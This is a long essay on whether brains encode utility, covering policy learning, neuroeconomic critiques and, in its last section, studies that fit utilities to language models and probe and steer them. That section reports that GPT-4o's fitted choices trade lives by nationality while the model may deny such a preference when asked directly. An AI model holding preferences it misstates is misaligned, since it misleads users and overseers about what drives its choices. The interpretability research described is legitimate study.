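Someone who recorded from a brain that worked this way would still find activity that correlated with value. The four partly learned weights correlate with the drops of juice at 0.67 and the final weights at 0.52, although in both sets two equally good actions have very different weights. The critic would be even easier to mistake for a value signal. A trained animal nearly always takes the best action, so the reward it expects in a situation is close to the value of the option it is about to choose. A cell that encoded this expected reward would look much like one of Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's chosen value cells.

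Hayden and Niv also give the example of a swarm of bees choosing a site for a hive. Sites differ on roughly 20 features, such as size and exposure to wind. Each scout checks only three or four of these, and checks them badly, then signals to the other bees how good the site seemed. The sites compete for supporters, and the more a site has, the faster it gains others. A biologist would find that the scouts' signals correlated weakly with the quality of the sites, although no bee had worked out any site's overall value. Hayden and Niv think the same could happen in the brain.

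Offer value cells are harder to explain in this way. Their response to a juice usually stays the same whatever the alternative juice is. The weight of an action should change with the alternative, because a policy can favour one action only at the expense of the others. Hayden and Niv reply that most studies have found responses that do depend on the alternatives. However, the experiments on range adaptation showed that much of that dependence develops over many trials, whereas a policy would have to change immediately when a better offer appeared.

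### Learning from the outcome not chosen

Li and Daw (2011, *Signals in human striatum are appropriate for policy update*) scanned people as they chose between two options that paid out with different probabilities. After each choice, participants saw both the reward they had received and the reward the other option would have given them. A learner who kept a value for each option would compare each reward with what she had expected from that option, whereas one who kept only a tendency to choose one option over the other could compare the two rewards directly. If she got 5 and could have had 8, she would become less inclined to choose the same option again, whatever she had expected.

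Activity in the striatum varied in opposite directions with the obtained and the forgone reward, and did not vary with the expected reward. Li and Daw concluded that the signal was suited to updating a relative preference rather than separate values. The evidence from other studies is more mixed. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* reports a striatal signal that rose with the difference between the two outcomes but fell with the difference people had expected, which makes it a surprise signal for relative value. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning* (2017) found some signals that fit an actor and a critic, and others that fit the updating of values for individual actions. The brain may therefore learn in both ways.

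Conditioning experiments, in which animals learn that a cue predicts a reward, also support policy learning. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) reports that a model that learned a policy directly explained the animals' behaviour better than one that learned values. It also proposes that dopamine sets how fast animals learn from their actions, instead of carrying the surprise signal of the standard model. If so, researchers would need a new explanation for why dopamine responses matched utility in Stauffer's monkeys.

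Hayden and Niv cite a striking behavioural result from *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues, 2015). In each of four scanning sessions, 28 people learned about four pairs of unfamiliar symbols. In two pairs, one symbol won €0.50 on 75% of trials and the other on 25%, and otherwise they paid nothing. In the other two pairs, one symbol lost €0.50 on 25% of trials and the other on 75%. For one winning pair and one losing pair, people saw only the outcome of the symbol they chose. For the other two pairs, they also saw what the unchosen symbol would have brought.

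People learned to avoid losses as well as they learned to win. Palminteri and colleagues then showed them every possible pair of the last session's eight symbols and asked which symbol had the higher value. Among the symbols learned with full feedback, people chose the better losing symbol more often than the worse winning symbol, although on average the first lost 12.5 cents and the second gained 12.5 cents. This reversal did not appear for the symbols learned with partial feedback.

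Policy learning offers a simple explanation. People had learned to take the better losing symbol in its pair and to avoid the worse winning symbol in its pair. If they had learned only these tendencies, they might carry them into new pairings. Hayden and Niv say that value learning can't explain the result.

That is true only if the learner values outcomes on a fixed scale. Palminteri and colleagues' preferred model also learns the average value of each pair, which they call the context value, and judges outcomes relative to it. Avoiding a loss then counts as a gain, because doing nothing is better than the average outcome in a losing pair. For a symbol that the person has learned about fully,

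adjusted value = average payoff − context value

The true context values are +25 cents for a winning pair and −25 for a losing pair, a gap of 50 cents. When Palminteri and colleagues fitted the model to people's choices, the estimated gap was 33.6 cents after full feedback and 22.4 cents after partial feedback. If the estimated context values were symmetric around zero, the adjusted values, in cents, would be as follows.

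| Symbol | Average payoff | Adjusted, full feedback | Adjusted, partial feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 75% of the time | 37.5 | 20.7 | 26.3 |
| Wins 25% of the time | 12.5 | −4.3 | 1.3 |
| Loses 25% of the time | −12.5 | 4.3 | −1.3 |
| Loses 75% of the time | −37.5 | −20.7 | −26.3 |

In the table, the two middle symbols change places only after full feedback, as they did in people's choices. The adjusted values also account for a result that a pure policy learner can't easily produce. During learning, people took the better winning symbol about as often as the better losing symbol, so the two tendencies should have been about equally strong. But in the test they chose the better winning symbol more often. Palminteri and colleagues concluded that the choices reflected something between absolute values and past tendencies. Activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum also fitted the adjusted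 values better than the absolute ones.

The experiment is therefore good evidence against the kind of value Hayden and Niv define, in which an item's worth doesn't depend on its alternatives, but poor evidence that people learned no values at all. The test was also limited because no money was at stake, though the experimenters asked people to answer as if it were.

### Value while learning

Sripada replies to Hayden and Niv that policy learning still relies on a common currency, but during learning instead of during choice. To adjust the weights, the brain has to register how good the results of an action were. If an animal learns from food, water and safety, these results need a common scale because they all change the same set of weights. He therefore distinguishes value in the decision phase, when the chooser compares the options, from value in the learning phase, when value only shapes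 the policy. After learning, an animal can act quickly, which is useful for routine movements.

Sripada also argues that the finished weights contain information about value. In rock-paper-scissors, the best policy is to play each move a third of the time, and he thinks that weights of one third show that this policy maximises expected value. This is a very thin sense of information about value. A patient who takes the blue tablet on her doctor's instruction benefits from the doctor's comparison of several tablets without comparing them herself.

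The argument about learning is stronger. Hayden and Niv grant that models of learning from reward presuppose a common currency for rewards, but deny that it must have economic properties such as transitivity. Yet they define value as the worth of a single outcome, which is what an actor-critic learner needs when the juice arrives. A brain that learns policies could therefore choose without computing values and still compute them when it receives rewards.

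To remove computed values from learning as well, Hayden and Niv would need a learner that registers only which of two outcomes is better. An experiment could test whether an animal learns this way. Suppose option A always gives 2 drops of juice, while option B gives 1 drop on 80% of trials and 10 drops on the other 20%. An animal that sees both outcomes and registers only which is better will drift towards A, which gives more juice on 80% of trials. An animal that registers the amounts will tend to drift towards B, which gives 2.8 drops on average. The experimenter would first have to measure the animal's attitude to risk, because a risk-averse animal might choose A anyway.

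### Choosing how to choose

Sripada's second reply concerns disagreements between systems in the brain. Suppose one system estimates that option A is worth 12 and option B is worth 4, while another has learned a policy that favours B. The second system has no number to compare with the first one's 12. Sripada suggests that the brain instead compares the systems, using each one's past accuracy, its speed and the effort it takes to estimate the expected value of following it. He calls this meta-level valuation and extends it to the choice between heuristics.

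Sripada reports some evidence that people choose decision strategies by their value. Kool, Gershman and Cushman found that people planned more carefully when accurate choices earned more, but not when planning failed to make their choices more accurate. People who simply thought harder whenever the stakes were high would not show that pattern. Lieder and Griffiths compared a model in which people learn the value of each strategy, taking into account the time it requires, with three simpler accounts of how people pick strategies. Sripada says the results supported the value model, though he doesn't regard the evidence as decisive.

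Even if Sripada is right, neither of his replies establishes a value signal for the options at the moment of choice. In his first reply, he concedes that a policy learner has none. He also agrees that people who use a heuristic do not choose among the options directly on the basis of value. Meta-level value may operate just before a choice, but it is the value of a method, not of an option. Someone could rate a quick rule above careful weighing without her brain assigning any number to an apple or an orange. Glimcher needs a number for each option, so his claim has to rest on the choices in which people do weigh the options, such as those that decision field theory describes.

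Sripada would give up his view wherever people turn out to choose by ranks or fixed rules, and he says it would be false overall if most of the mechanisms he proposes proved wrong. This is a fair standard, but the view now gives value so many possible roles that evidence against one can leave the others untouched. People who didn't compare values when choosing might still have used them while learning or when picking a rule. Each claim therefore needs its own test. The evidence against meta-level value would be that fixed cues predict people's strategies better than the learned value of those strategies does.

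To test whether a monkey computes values when it chooses, an experimenter could adapt the devaluation experiments by letting it drink its fill of grape juice outside the task and then offering it grape or apple. A monkey that compares current values should want more grape for the same amount of apple on the first trial. A monkey with a learned policy should choose as before until it takes the grape and finds it less rewarding. The monkey must never have done the task while full of grape juice, or it could have learned a separate policy for that situation. The size of the shift also matters, because a monkey that merely avoided grape juice could be following a rule. A fixed rule would be a much less likely explanation if the value of one drop of grape fell from three drops of apple to two, and fell to somewhere in between when the monkey drank half as much.

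## What the signals imply for utility

The neuroscientists who found these signals may be right that cells in the monkey OFC encode how much the animal wants each juice, that the human vmPFC represents the value of food and money on one scale, and that stimulating the OFC cells changes choices by changing values. These findings might still have no bearing on utility, because decision theorists defined it without reference to the brain.

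### Economics without minds

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), two Princeton economists, argue in *The Case for Mindless Economics* that brain signals imply nothing about utility. In their view, an economic model uses utility to describe and predict choices and contains no assumptions about the processes that produce them, so brain data can neither support nor refute it. If a woman's choices maximise some utility function, the model is right about her, whatever her neurons do. A post on Econlib (2006) illustrates the principle with a study of cats, which could not disprove a theorem about prime numbers. The post's author thinks the principle is sensible but complains that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making their conclusion true by definition.

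In *The case for mindful economics*, Camerer similarly complains that excluding everything except choices draws a boundary around economics without showing that the boundary is in the right place. He takes more seriously the claim that economists can describe psychologists' findings in terms of preferences, beliefs and constraints. They often can. For example, restaurant customers who drink alcohol tip about two percentage points more, and an economist can say that alcohol and tipping are complements, like bread and butter. But fitting a finding is weak evidence for a theory that could fit any finding, and Camerer thinks that at some point it is simpler to borrow concepts from other sciences.

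Gul and Pesendorfer had also objected that neuroeconomists could not give one example of a brain scan revealing a parameter of choice, such as a person's aversion to risk. Camerer replies with an experiment on ambiguity aversion, the common dislike of bets with unknown odds. Hsu, Camerer and three colleagues estimated each participant's ambiguity aversion from choices about money, and found less activity in the right OFC of participants who were less averse. They extrapolated this relationship to zero activity and predicted a parameter of 0.85 for patients with damage to the area. The patients' choices later gave an estimate of 0.82.

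The prediction could easily have failed, so its success is good evidence that brain data can help to predict choices. It is weaker evidence that utility is real, because economists devised the parameter to summarise choices, and the experimenters needed choices to connect it with brain activity. A constructivist can accept the result and treat the activity as a useful indicator of how people choose.

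Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, takes a position between the two sides and explains why many economists are unmoved. Let y be what a person buys, x the conditions economists can observe, such as prices and taxes, and ω everything else about her. Economists want to know the function f in

y = f(x, ω)

Neuroeconomists put her brain activity, z, in the middle:

z = Z(x, ω) and y = Y(z, x, ω)

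Substituting the first of these into the second gives f again. Suppose one shopper buys five chocolate bars at $1 and three at $2 because the higher price lowers a value signal, and another buys the same numbers by following a rule. Their brains work differently, but a government that wants to know how a sales tax would affect their purchases needs only f, which is the same for both. If their brains led them to respond differently to the tax, economists could hope to see the difference in sales figures.

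Bernheim thinks this argument leaves some room for neuroscience, because the data economists need are sometimes missing or poor. Camerer gives the example of a product unlike anything on the market, for which no past choices exist. Bernheim is less impressed by Camerer's comparison with the theory of the firm, in which economists stopped treating companies as black boxes and studied the contracts inside them. Economists study exchange, he argues, and people make exchanges inside firms but not inside a mind. He also compares the black box to a Russian doll, because a neural model leaves its own parts unexplained, and asks whether good economics must go all the way down to string theory.

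In Bernheim's framework, whether brain data are useful is a separate question from whether utility is real. The brain activity z could improve forecasts without containing a value for anything, and he notes that modern economists can regard utility functions as "mere constructs that economists invent to summarize systematic behavioral patterns".

Gul and Pesendorfer are right that no brain recording could refute von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because the theorem is mathematics. But if utility theory makes no claim about brains, as they argue, constructivists can't use its success to show that brains contain no such quantity. Their argument also applies only to people who equate preferring with choosing. If a preference is instead a judgement that explains a choice, as most philosophers and decision theorists think, evidence about what happens before the choice can be relevant to it.

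Economists may not rely on choices as strictly as Gul and Pesendorfer suppose. In *How mindless is standard economics really?*, Schipper argues that standard economics already makes meaningful use of other evidence, because a theory based only on choice has content that no general choice procedure can reveal. If he is right, the ban on non-choice evidence doesn't match what economists do, but firing rates may still not be the evidence they need.

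### Three things called utility

Some neuroeconomists go further and want to replace the economists' utility with a neural one. Fumagalli (2013), in *The Futile Search for True Utility*, argues against them. He had already made the case in his doctoral thesis, *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroeconomics* (2011), where he distinguishes three notions of utility:

- **Decision utility** is a mathematical representation of preferences that a theorist infers from choices.
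- **Experienced utility** is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others estimate it by asking people how they feel, or by measuring bodily signs.
- **Neural utility** is a value signal in the activity of particular brain areas.

Fumagalli groups experienced and neural utility together as "true utility", because their advocates usually take them to be objective quantities.

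Decision utility and experienced utility can rank the same options in opposite orders. People judge a past unpleasant episode mostly by its worst moment and its end, and hardly at all by how long it lasted. Suppose a medical procedure causes pain of 8 out of 10 in each of two minutes, and a longer version adds a third minute at 4. The total pain rises from 16 to 20, but the average of the worst and last moments falls from 8 to 6. People remember the longer version as less bad, so they may choose to repeat it rather than the shorter one.

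No brain signal could match both notions here, because a signal that followed choice would favour the longer procedure and one that followed total pain would favour the shorter. Anyone who claims that the brain computes utility therefore has to specify which kind. Sripada, for example, defines value in the common currency by its role in selecting between options and leaves open its connection with pleasure and pain. He thinks most neuroeconomists understand it this way.

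Fumagalli doubts that neural utility can tell economists much that they don't already know. Researchers can only find out which brain areas carry it by comparing brain activity with choices or reports of satisfaction, so it is unclear how the activity could correct those choices or reports. Fumagalli cites Bernheim, who asks why anyone would scan a person's brain to make a noisy prediction of an answer she would give if asked.

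An instrument can sometimes correct the standard that people used to set it. People once set their clocks by the sun, but clocks became regular enough to show that the time from one noon to the next varies over the year. The evidence was that many clocks agreed with one another and disagreed with the sun. Neural signals would need similar support to correct choices. If several independent measures of brain activity gave the same value for an apple to someone, and her choices implied a different value, there would be a reason to doubt that her choices showed what the apple was worth to her. So far, researchers have used choices, bids or ratings as the standard for recordings and scans.

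The same data also fit several accounts of how the brain arrives at a value. Activity during a choice might reflect a present feeling, a feeling from anticipating the outcome, or a total of feelings expected at different times. Fumagalli also pointed out that the brain areas involved have other functions, and that different rewards often activated different circuits. The last point has weakened since 2011, because the meta-analyses of 2013 and 2014 found the same core regions for many kinds of reward. But the vmPFC signal also seems to depend on how well an option serves the person's current goal, so it is still open to several interpretations.

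Fumagalli's conceptual objections don't depend on the state of the evidence. One is that a firing rate is cardinal and decision utility is not. The contrast holds for utilities that only rank options. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities also fix the relative sizes of differences in utility, so a firing rate adds only a unit and a zero.

A better objection is that the consistency requirements of decision utility "have no echo" in neurophysiology, a phrase Fumagalli borrows from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may have made a mistake, and she may want to revise her preferences once she notices, but a group of neurons that fires in the corresponding pattern hasn't made a mistake. When philosophers use decision theory to advise people, they describe how preferences ought to fit together, and no measurement of a brain can replace that. This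 doesn't refute the realist's claim about how people in fact choose, but it limits what that claim could achieve.

In *(F)utility Exposed* (2022), Fumagalli extends the criticism to public policy. He argues that even reliable measurements of neural utility could not directly inform judgements about people's welfare. The stimulation experiment illustrates the difficulty. A weak current in the OFC made some monkeys favour one juice more strongly, so if welfare consisted of the signal, the current would have made that juice better for them. It is more natural to say that the juice was as good for them as before and that the current interfered with how they valued it.

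### Value neurons and preference neurons

Hayden and Niv describe a difficulty in identifying neural signals of value, which they call the relativity problem. If a woman prefers apples to pears and one of her neurons fires more for apples, the neuron may encode how much each fruit is worth to her, or only that she prefers apples. To find out which, an experimenter needs a case in which she doesn't prefer the option she values more. But economists define value by preference, so by their definition no such case exists.

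A realist could instead define value by, for example, how much a food benefits the body. Value would then differ from preference whenever someone wanted food that was bad for her. But a cell whose firing tracked that benefit would predict her choices poorly, and it would not be a candidate for utility.

Signals recorded without a choice don't settle whether the brain stores a value for each good or only a ranking. In the experiments described earlier, people saw goods one at a time, and their brain activity helped to predict which goods they chose later. Success in predicting the outcomes of all 190 possible pairings of 20 goods from one measurement of each would be hard to explain if the brain encoded only comparisons between the options in front of it. But a stored ranking would explain it just as well as a value, since the brain could respond to each good according to its place in the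 ranking.

Signals that predict errors are another possibility. Suppose the woman takes the pear instead of the apple on one trial in ten. If the signal is higher for the pear than for the apple on only those trials, it differs from her usual preference. Wu and Glimcher report that activity in valuation regions predicts inconsistent choices, so the signal is not merely a record of what she usually chooses. But it still agrees with what she chose on those trials, and Hayden and Niv could reply that the cells encode her preference at that moment.

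The opposite kind of error would be more informative. Suppose she takes the pear while the signal still favours the apple, then swaps it for the apple at the first chance. The signal would then be a better guide to what she wanted than her first choice. But this would show only that value can differ from choice. Most people would say that she preferred the apple all along and took the pear by mistake, so value and preference would still agree.

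A realist doesn't have to separate value from preference, which no experiment could do if the two agree by definition. She thinks differences in value cause preferences, so she expects the two to go together, just as a difference in weight goes with the tilt of a balance. She has to show that the signal contains more than an order, and the sizes of the differences allow a test. In the random utility formula given earlier, the difference in value between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. So if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A should beat C 88% of the time. A ranking alone doesn't predict this figure. If brain activity recorded separately for A, B and C also put B midway between the other two, choices and brain activity would both support the same spacing, which a ranking doesn't contain.

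### A real signal and a constructed utility

A constructivist could accept that result and still deny that the signal is utility. Sripada's two kinds of common currency show how. The axiomatic kind summarises preferences, and the mechanistic kind generates them. Realists and constructivists usually argue over which description is true of utility. Sripada argues that they describe two different things, and that a person could have either without the other. The table gives an example of each combination.

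| | Choices satisfy the axioms | Choices violate the axioms |
|---|---|---|
| The brain uses a value scale | Someone whose brain gives each prize a fixed value and each gamble the average value of its prizes | An employer whose preference between two job candidates changes when a third one resembles the first |
| The brain does not use a value scale | Someone who follows a consistent memorised ranking of every gamble | Someone who follows the priority heuristic and prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, D to E, and E to A |

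By the theorem, the people in the left-hand column have a utility function, whatever happens in their brains. Recordings could reveal a value scale in anyone in the top row, even someone whose choices are inconsistent. Finding such a scale in the employer would explain her choices, but she still would not have a utility function.

Sripada's claim is about a mechanism, so brain signals can be evidence for it despite Gul and Pesendorfer's argument. But it is less specific than the theorem. Under the theorem, the realist could look for a brain state in which B stands exactly six tenths of the way from C to A, whereas Sripada requires only a scale of magnitudes that influences choice. On that scale, a second glass of water can be worth less than the first, and there can be an ideal amount of water beyond which more is worse. He doesn't require a gamble to be worth the average of its prizes, so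 evidence for his currency could accumulate without supporting expected utility.

Sripada also acknowledges rivals to the mechanisms he relies on. One of the best developed is predictive processing, whose advocates claim to explain how the brain chooses between options without representing their values. He thinks such models still need a value signal to account for the data, but he describes the evidence as contested.

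### Goods or actions

Even if the brain has a mechanistic currency, neuroscientists disagree about whether it represents the value of goods or of actions. In *The utility of goods or actions?*, Petracca (2022) introduces the dispute with a choice between a peach and a mango. The brain might value the fruits themselves, or it might value the actions of grasping them. Padoa-Schioppa's model is based on goods, while Glimcher's early recordings from cells that fire before eye movements suggested a model based on actions.

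Suppose the peach is worth 6 and the mango 5, but the peach is on a high shelf and the effort of reaching it subtracts 2. An action-based brain compares 4 for reaching up with 5 for picking up the mango. A good-based brain can reach the same result by treating "a peach on a high shelf" as a good worth 4. Both models predict the same choice, so only brain recordings could distinguish them. If the person switches hands at no extra effort, a signal for the movement should change, but a signal for the good should not.

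Padoa-Schioppa's OFC cells seem to encode the value of goods rather than actions, since very few of them respond to the direction of the eye movement. But Petracca points to recordings in which the OFC encoded payoffs, the lateral prefrontal cortex encoded probability, and the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner wall of the frontal lobe, encoded payoff, probability and effort together. The cingulate might send information about effort to the OFC, which combines it with the other information into the value of a good, or the OFC might send values to the cingulate, which combines them into the value of an action. Petracca thinks the existing data fit both possibilities.

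He is sympathetic to a third model, the neuroscientist Paul Cisek's distributed consensus model. In this model, the brain represents goods and possible movements at the same time, and each representation influences the other until they agree. Movements hardly matter when someone buys a house. Other decisions involve no goods and depend only on the representation of movements. Most decisions lie in between. A diner can choose between a Nebbiolo and a Negroamaro from the wine list, or pick up both bottles, read the labels and hold them to the light. Someone who pretends to study the dessert menu but always orders crème caramel may seem to be choosing between goods when she is only repeating an action.

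These examples give good reason to be cautious about generalising from monkeys that stare at a fixed point and then move their eyes, but they don't show that the good-based model is wrong about the monkeys. Petracca's more important criticism is of how the model's defenders use it. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad wrote that "economic choice is essentially choice between goods rather than choice between actions", and Padoa-Schioppa would like neuroscientists eventually to define kinds of decision by their neural mechanisms. Under such a definition, choosing a wine from the list might be an economic choice, while choosing it with the bottles in hand might not be. Petracca finds the distinction arbitrary. The definition would also protect the theory from evidence, since any choice made without the expected signal would fall outside the theory's scope.

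Decision theory includes both kinds of value. It assigns utilities to outcomes and uses them to calculate the expected utility of each act. In the umbrella example, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 4 when the chance of rain is 60%. If the forecast improves to 20%, leaving it at home is worth 8, but the utilities of getting wet and staying dry don't change. A signal for actions should therefore change with the forecast, while a signal for goods should stay the same. An action-based brain might learn the value of leaving the umbrella at home from experience and never assign a value to getting wet. Its signals could match expected utilities even if nothing in it corresponded to the utilities of outcomes.

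### When the signal and utility disagree

Anyone who identifies the signal with utility has to explain cases in which the two differ. The woman in the earlier example is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, so B's utility is six tenths of the way from C's to A's. Suppose experimenters record 10, 20 and 30 impulses per second for C, B and A, which puts B only halfway. The average rate for the gamble is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10, or 22, compared with 20 for B. If she chose the option with the higher average rate, she would prefer the gamble, but she is indifferent.

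Realists can keep the utility that fits the woman's choices, but then the signal is at most one of its causes. If they instead call the signal utility, then utility is not what the theorem describes, because the woman doesn't maximise the signal's average. The same problem arises outside this invented example. People's bids for a snack change with the snacks they have recently bid on, and normalisation makes the response to an option depend on what else is available.

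Some disagreements are harmless. Rates of 10, 22 and 30 would differ from the utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 only in their unit and zero, so the realist could say that the brain selects one scale from the many that the theorem allows. Temperature provides a precedent. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different units and zeros, and neither zero marks the absence of heat. Physicists later discovered that temperature has a lowest possible value, and the kelvin scale starts there, so 200 kelvin is twice the temperature of 100 kelvin. A natural scale for utility would add to the theory by giving a meaning to "A is worth three times as much as C".

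However, the lowest temperature is the same whichever thermometer one uses, while cells differ in their baselines and slopes. A second cell that fired 5, 29 and 45 times a second for C, B and A would fit her choices equally well, but on its scale A would be worth nine times as much as C. Range adaptation adds to the problem because each cell's slope changes with the range of offers. The brain would then supply as many scales as the theorem allows, unless some later stage, after the correction for adaptation, uses a single one. No choice of scale could make the rates of 10, 20 and 30 fit her choices, because they put B halfway from C to A, and every scale the theorem allows puts it six tenths of the way.

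The realist might suggest that a later circuit transforms the signal, so that 20 impulses count as 22. This could be true, but a suitable curve can turn any set of firing rates into any set of utilities in the same order. To test the suggestion, experimenters would have to work out the curve from some prizes and then use it, unchanged, to predict choices about others.

Her best answer is to accept that the theorem doesn't describe the signal in general and argue that it does while conditions stay fixed. In Glimcher and Tymula's theory, for instance, a person keeps the same utility function for as long as her expectations stay the same. On this view, the fitted utilities are a snapshot of a real quantity in the person's brain that changes over time. This would explain why expected-utility theory often works within a single experiment and why people's choices are less consistent across settings.

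A drawback of this answer is that a person has no single utility function. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement needs to know what money will be worth to her in 30 years, and this week's values may be a poor guide. The signal also can't settle which of her values, measured at different times, she should trust. If she bids less for a chocolate bar because she has just been bidding on better snacks, she may think on reflection that her earlier bid was the right one, and the fact that her neurons changed along with her bid doesn't show that she is wrong.

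Stauffer and colleagues found that dopamine responses matched utilities measured from gambles. Experimenters could extend that work to test the idea of a snapshot by measuring a monkey's utility curve after a week of small rewards and again after a week of large ones, recording from the same kind of cell both times. If the curve and the responses changed shape together, the idea would have passed a serious test. If only the responses changed, those cells would not be carrying the utility behind the monkey's choices. If only the curve changed, something other than those cells must have altered the monkey's preferences.

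## Value signals inside language models

Researchers who study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can record every number a model computes, change any of them, and rerun the same choice from the same starting point. Neuroscientists, by contrast, have to infer a value signal from a few hundred cells or a blurred image of brain activity, and they can't return a brain to an earlier state to repeat a choice. Since 2025, several groups have looked inside language models for something like utility.

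Given a text, a language model computes how likely each possible next word is. To get a choice from it, researchers describe two options and ask for "A" or "B". In this section, a model "prefers" the option it picks more often, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to liking that option.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between two events at a time, drawn from 500 short descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot". They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured the first option, and repeated the questions to estimate how often it picked each event.

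They then fitted a random utility model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the noise in each option's utility follows a bell curve. This gives

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

where μ is an option's average utility, σ is its standard deviation, and Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Suppose that writing a poem has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while tidying a spreadsheet has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The square root is then 1, and the model picks the poem 84% of the time. If a maths problem has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the model picks it over the spreadsheet 98% of the time. The researchers work in the opposite direction, searching for the averages and standard deviations that make the observed choices most likely.

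As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the zero and the unit are arbitrary, but the sizes of the gaps between values are meaningful, here because a wider gap produces more consistent choices. These sizes depend on the assumption that the noise follows a bell curve, rather than on choices between gambles as in the theorem.

The fitted utilities described larger models better than smaller ones. In the largest, preferences among three randomly chosen options were circular less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so the utilities also predict behaviour beyond the questions used to fit them.

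Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense". But a model that had merely absorbed a consistent ranking from its training text would also pass their tests.

Mazeika and colleagues used constructed utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries. They fitted a curve of the form a × ln(N) + b to a model's utilities for N lives saved in each country, and worked out how many lives in one country equalled one life in another. By this calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny such a preference when asked directly. The rate is a fair summary of many choices, but it is a property of the fitted curves. Finding out whether anything inside the model trades lives at that rate would require examining its internal workings.

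### Training a probe to read the utilities

As a language model processes a text, it represents each word or part of a word by a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. In Gemma-3-27B, a model whose internals Google has made public, the list has 5,376 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

predicted utility = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

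If there are only two activations, 3 and 1, with weights of 0.5 and −1, and b is 0.2, the prediction is (0.5 × 3) + (−1 × 1) + 0.2 = 0.7. Training finds the weights that bring the predictions closest to the fitted utilities.

Researchers can also intervene by adding the probe's weights to the model's activations, which is called steering. In the example, this changes the activations to 3.5 and 0 and raises the prediction to 1.95. If the model's choices shift accordingly, the quantity that the probe measures has some influence on them.

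Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict each option's average utility and its variance. In larger models, the probes accounted for the models' choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. The researchers call this "direct evidence of utility representations" and compare it with the dopamine recordings by Stauffer, Lak and Schultz.

Probes are weaker evidence of utility than the dopamine responses are. The dopamine responses could have failed to match the monkeys' utilities, whereas training adjusts a probe's thousands of weights until its output resembles the model's. This fitting draws on anything in the activations that helps, including features that have nothing to do with value. If a model usually picks poems over spreadsheets, a probe can predict its choices well by detecting poems.

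### A preference vector in Gemma

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested such alternatives more thoroughly. They studied Gemma and a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B from Alibaba. Each model chose which of two tasks to complete, from a set of 6,000 that included requests from real users, competition mathematics, harmful requests and requests that set one value against another. The researchers fitted Thurstone utilities to the choices, trained a probe on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 to adjust the training, and tested the probe on the remaining 1,000. The test needed separate tasks because a probe with 5,376 weights could match 4,000 training utilities perfectly even if they were random.

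The probe read the activations at the marker that ends the user's message. Each message contained a single task, so the model had nothing to choose between. This is similar to the scanning experiments that predicted people's purchases from brain activity recorded while they only looked at the goods. On held-out tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When Gilg and colleagues trained the probe on 13 of 14 topics and tested it on the remaining one, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. The probe had therefore learned more than which topics a model prefers.

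A probe could still succeed on a new topic by detecting a descriptive feature, such as whether a request is harmful. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate program that converts text into numbers summarising its content. This probe did worse than those trained on the models' activations, and the gap widened on unseen topics. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about the model's choices that the encoder's summary lacks, though a better summary might narrow the gap.

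A more direct test keeps the task the same and changes how much the model prefers it. Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese". On tasks that matched the instruction, changes in the probe's output correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. They also gave the model a ten-sentence biography to adopt and changed one sentence so that the character either loved or hated one subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen, the probe's output rose more for the task on that subject than for any of the other 49 tasks.

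Gilg and colleagues tested how probe scores changed when a prompt told the model to play a man who takes pleasure in cruelty. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, placed a ready-made answer after each, and read the probe at the end of the answer. Without the prompt, Gemma's probe scored the harmless requests higher by 4.52. With it, the probe scored the harmful requests higher by 1.15. The encoder's probe scored the harmless requests higher by 3.23 without the prompt, and still scored them higher with it, by 1.01.

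The reversal is evidence that the probe tracks something closer to the model's current preferences than to the content of the text. But it appeared cleanly only in Gemma, at the end of the answer. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, the gap narrowed without changing sign. In a similar test with true and false statements, an instruction to lie did reverse the encoder's scores, so a description of the conversation is sometimes enough to produce a reversal.

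To test whether the direction affects choice, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from the activations for the other's. They tested 150 pairs of tasks in both orders, steering by up to 6% of the activations' typical size. Across this range, the rate at which Gemma picked a given task went from about 1% to about 99%. Steering by the same amount in a random direction had no effect. The researchers chose the range after seeing the results, so the exact percentages are exploratory, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on that decision.

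Steering only one of the two tasks produced about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, lowering the signal for one had a much larger effect than raising it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already rates most ordinary tasks highly, leaving little room for an increase.

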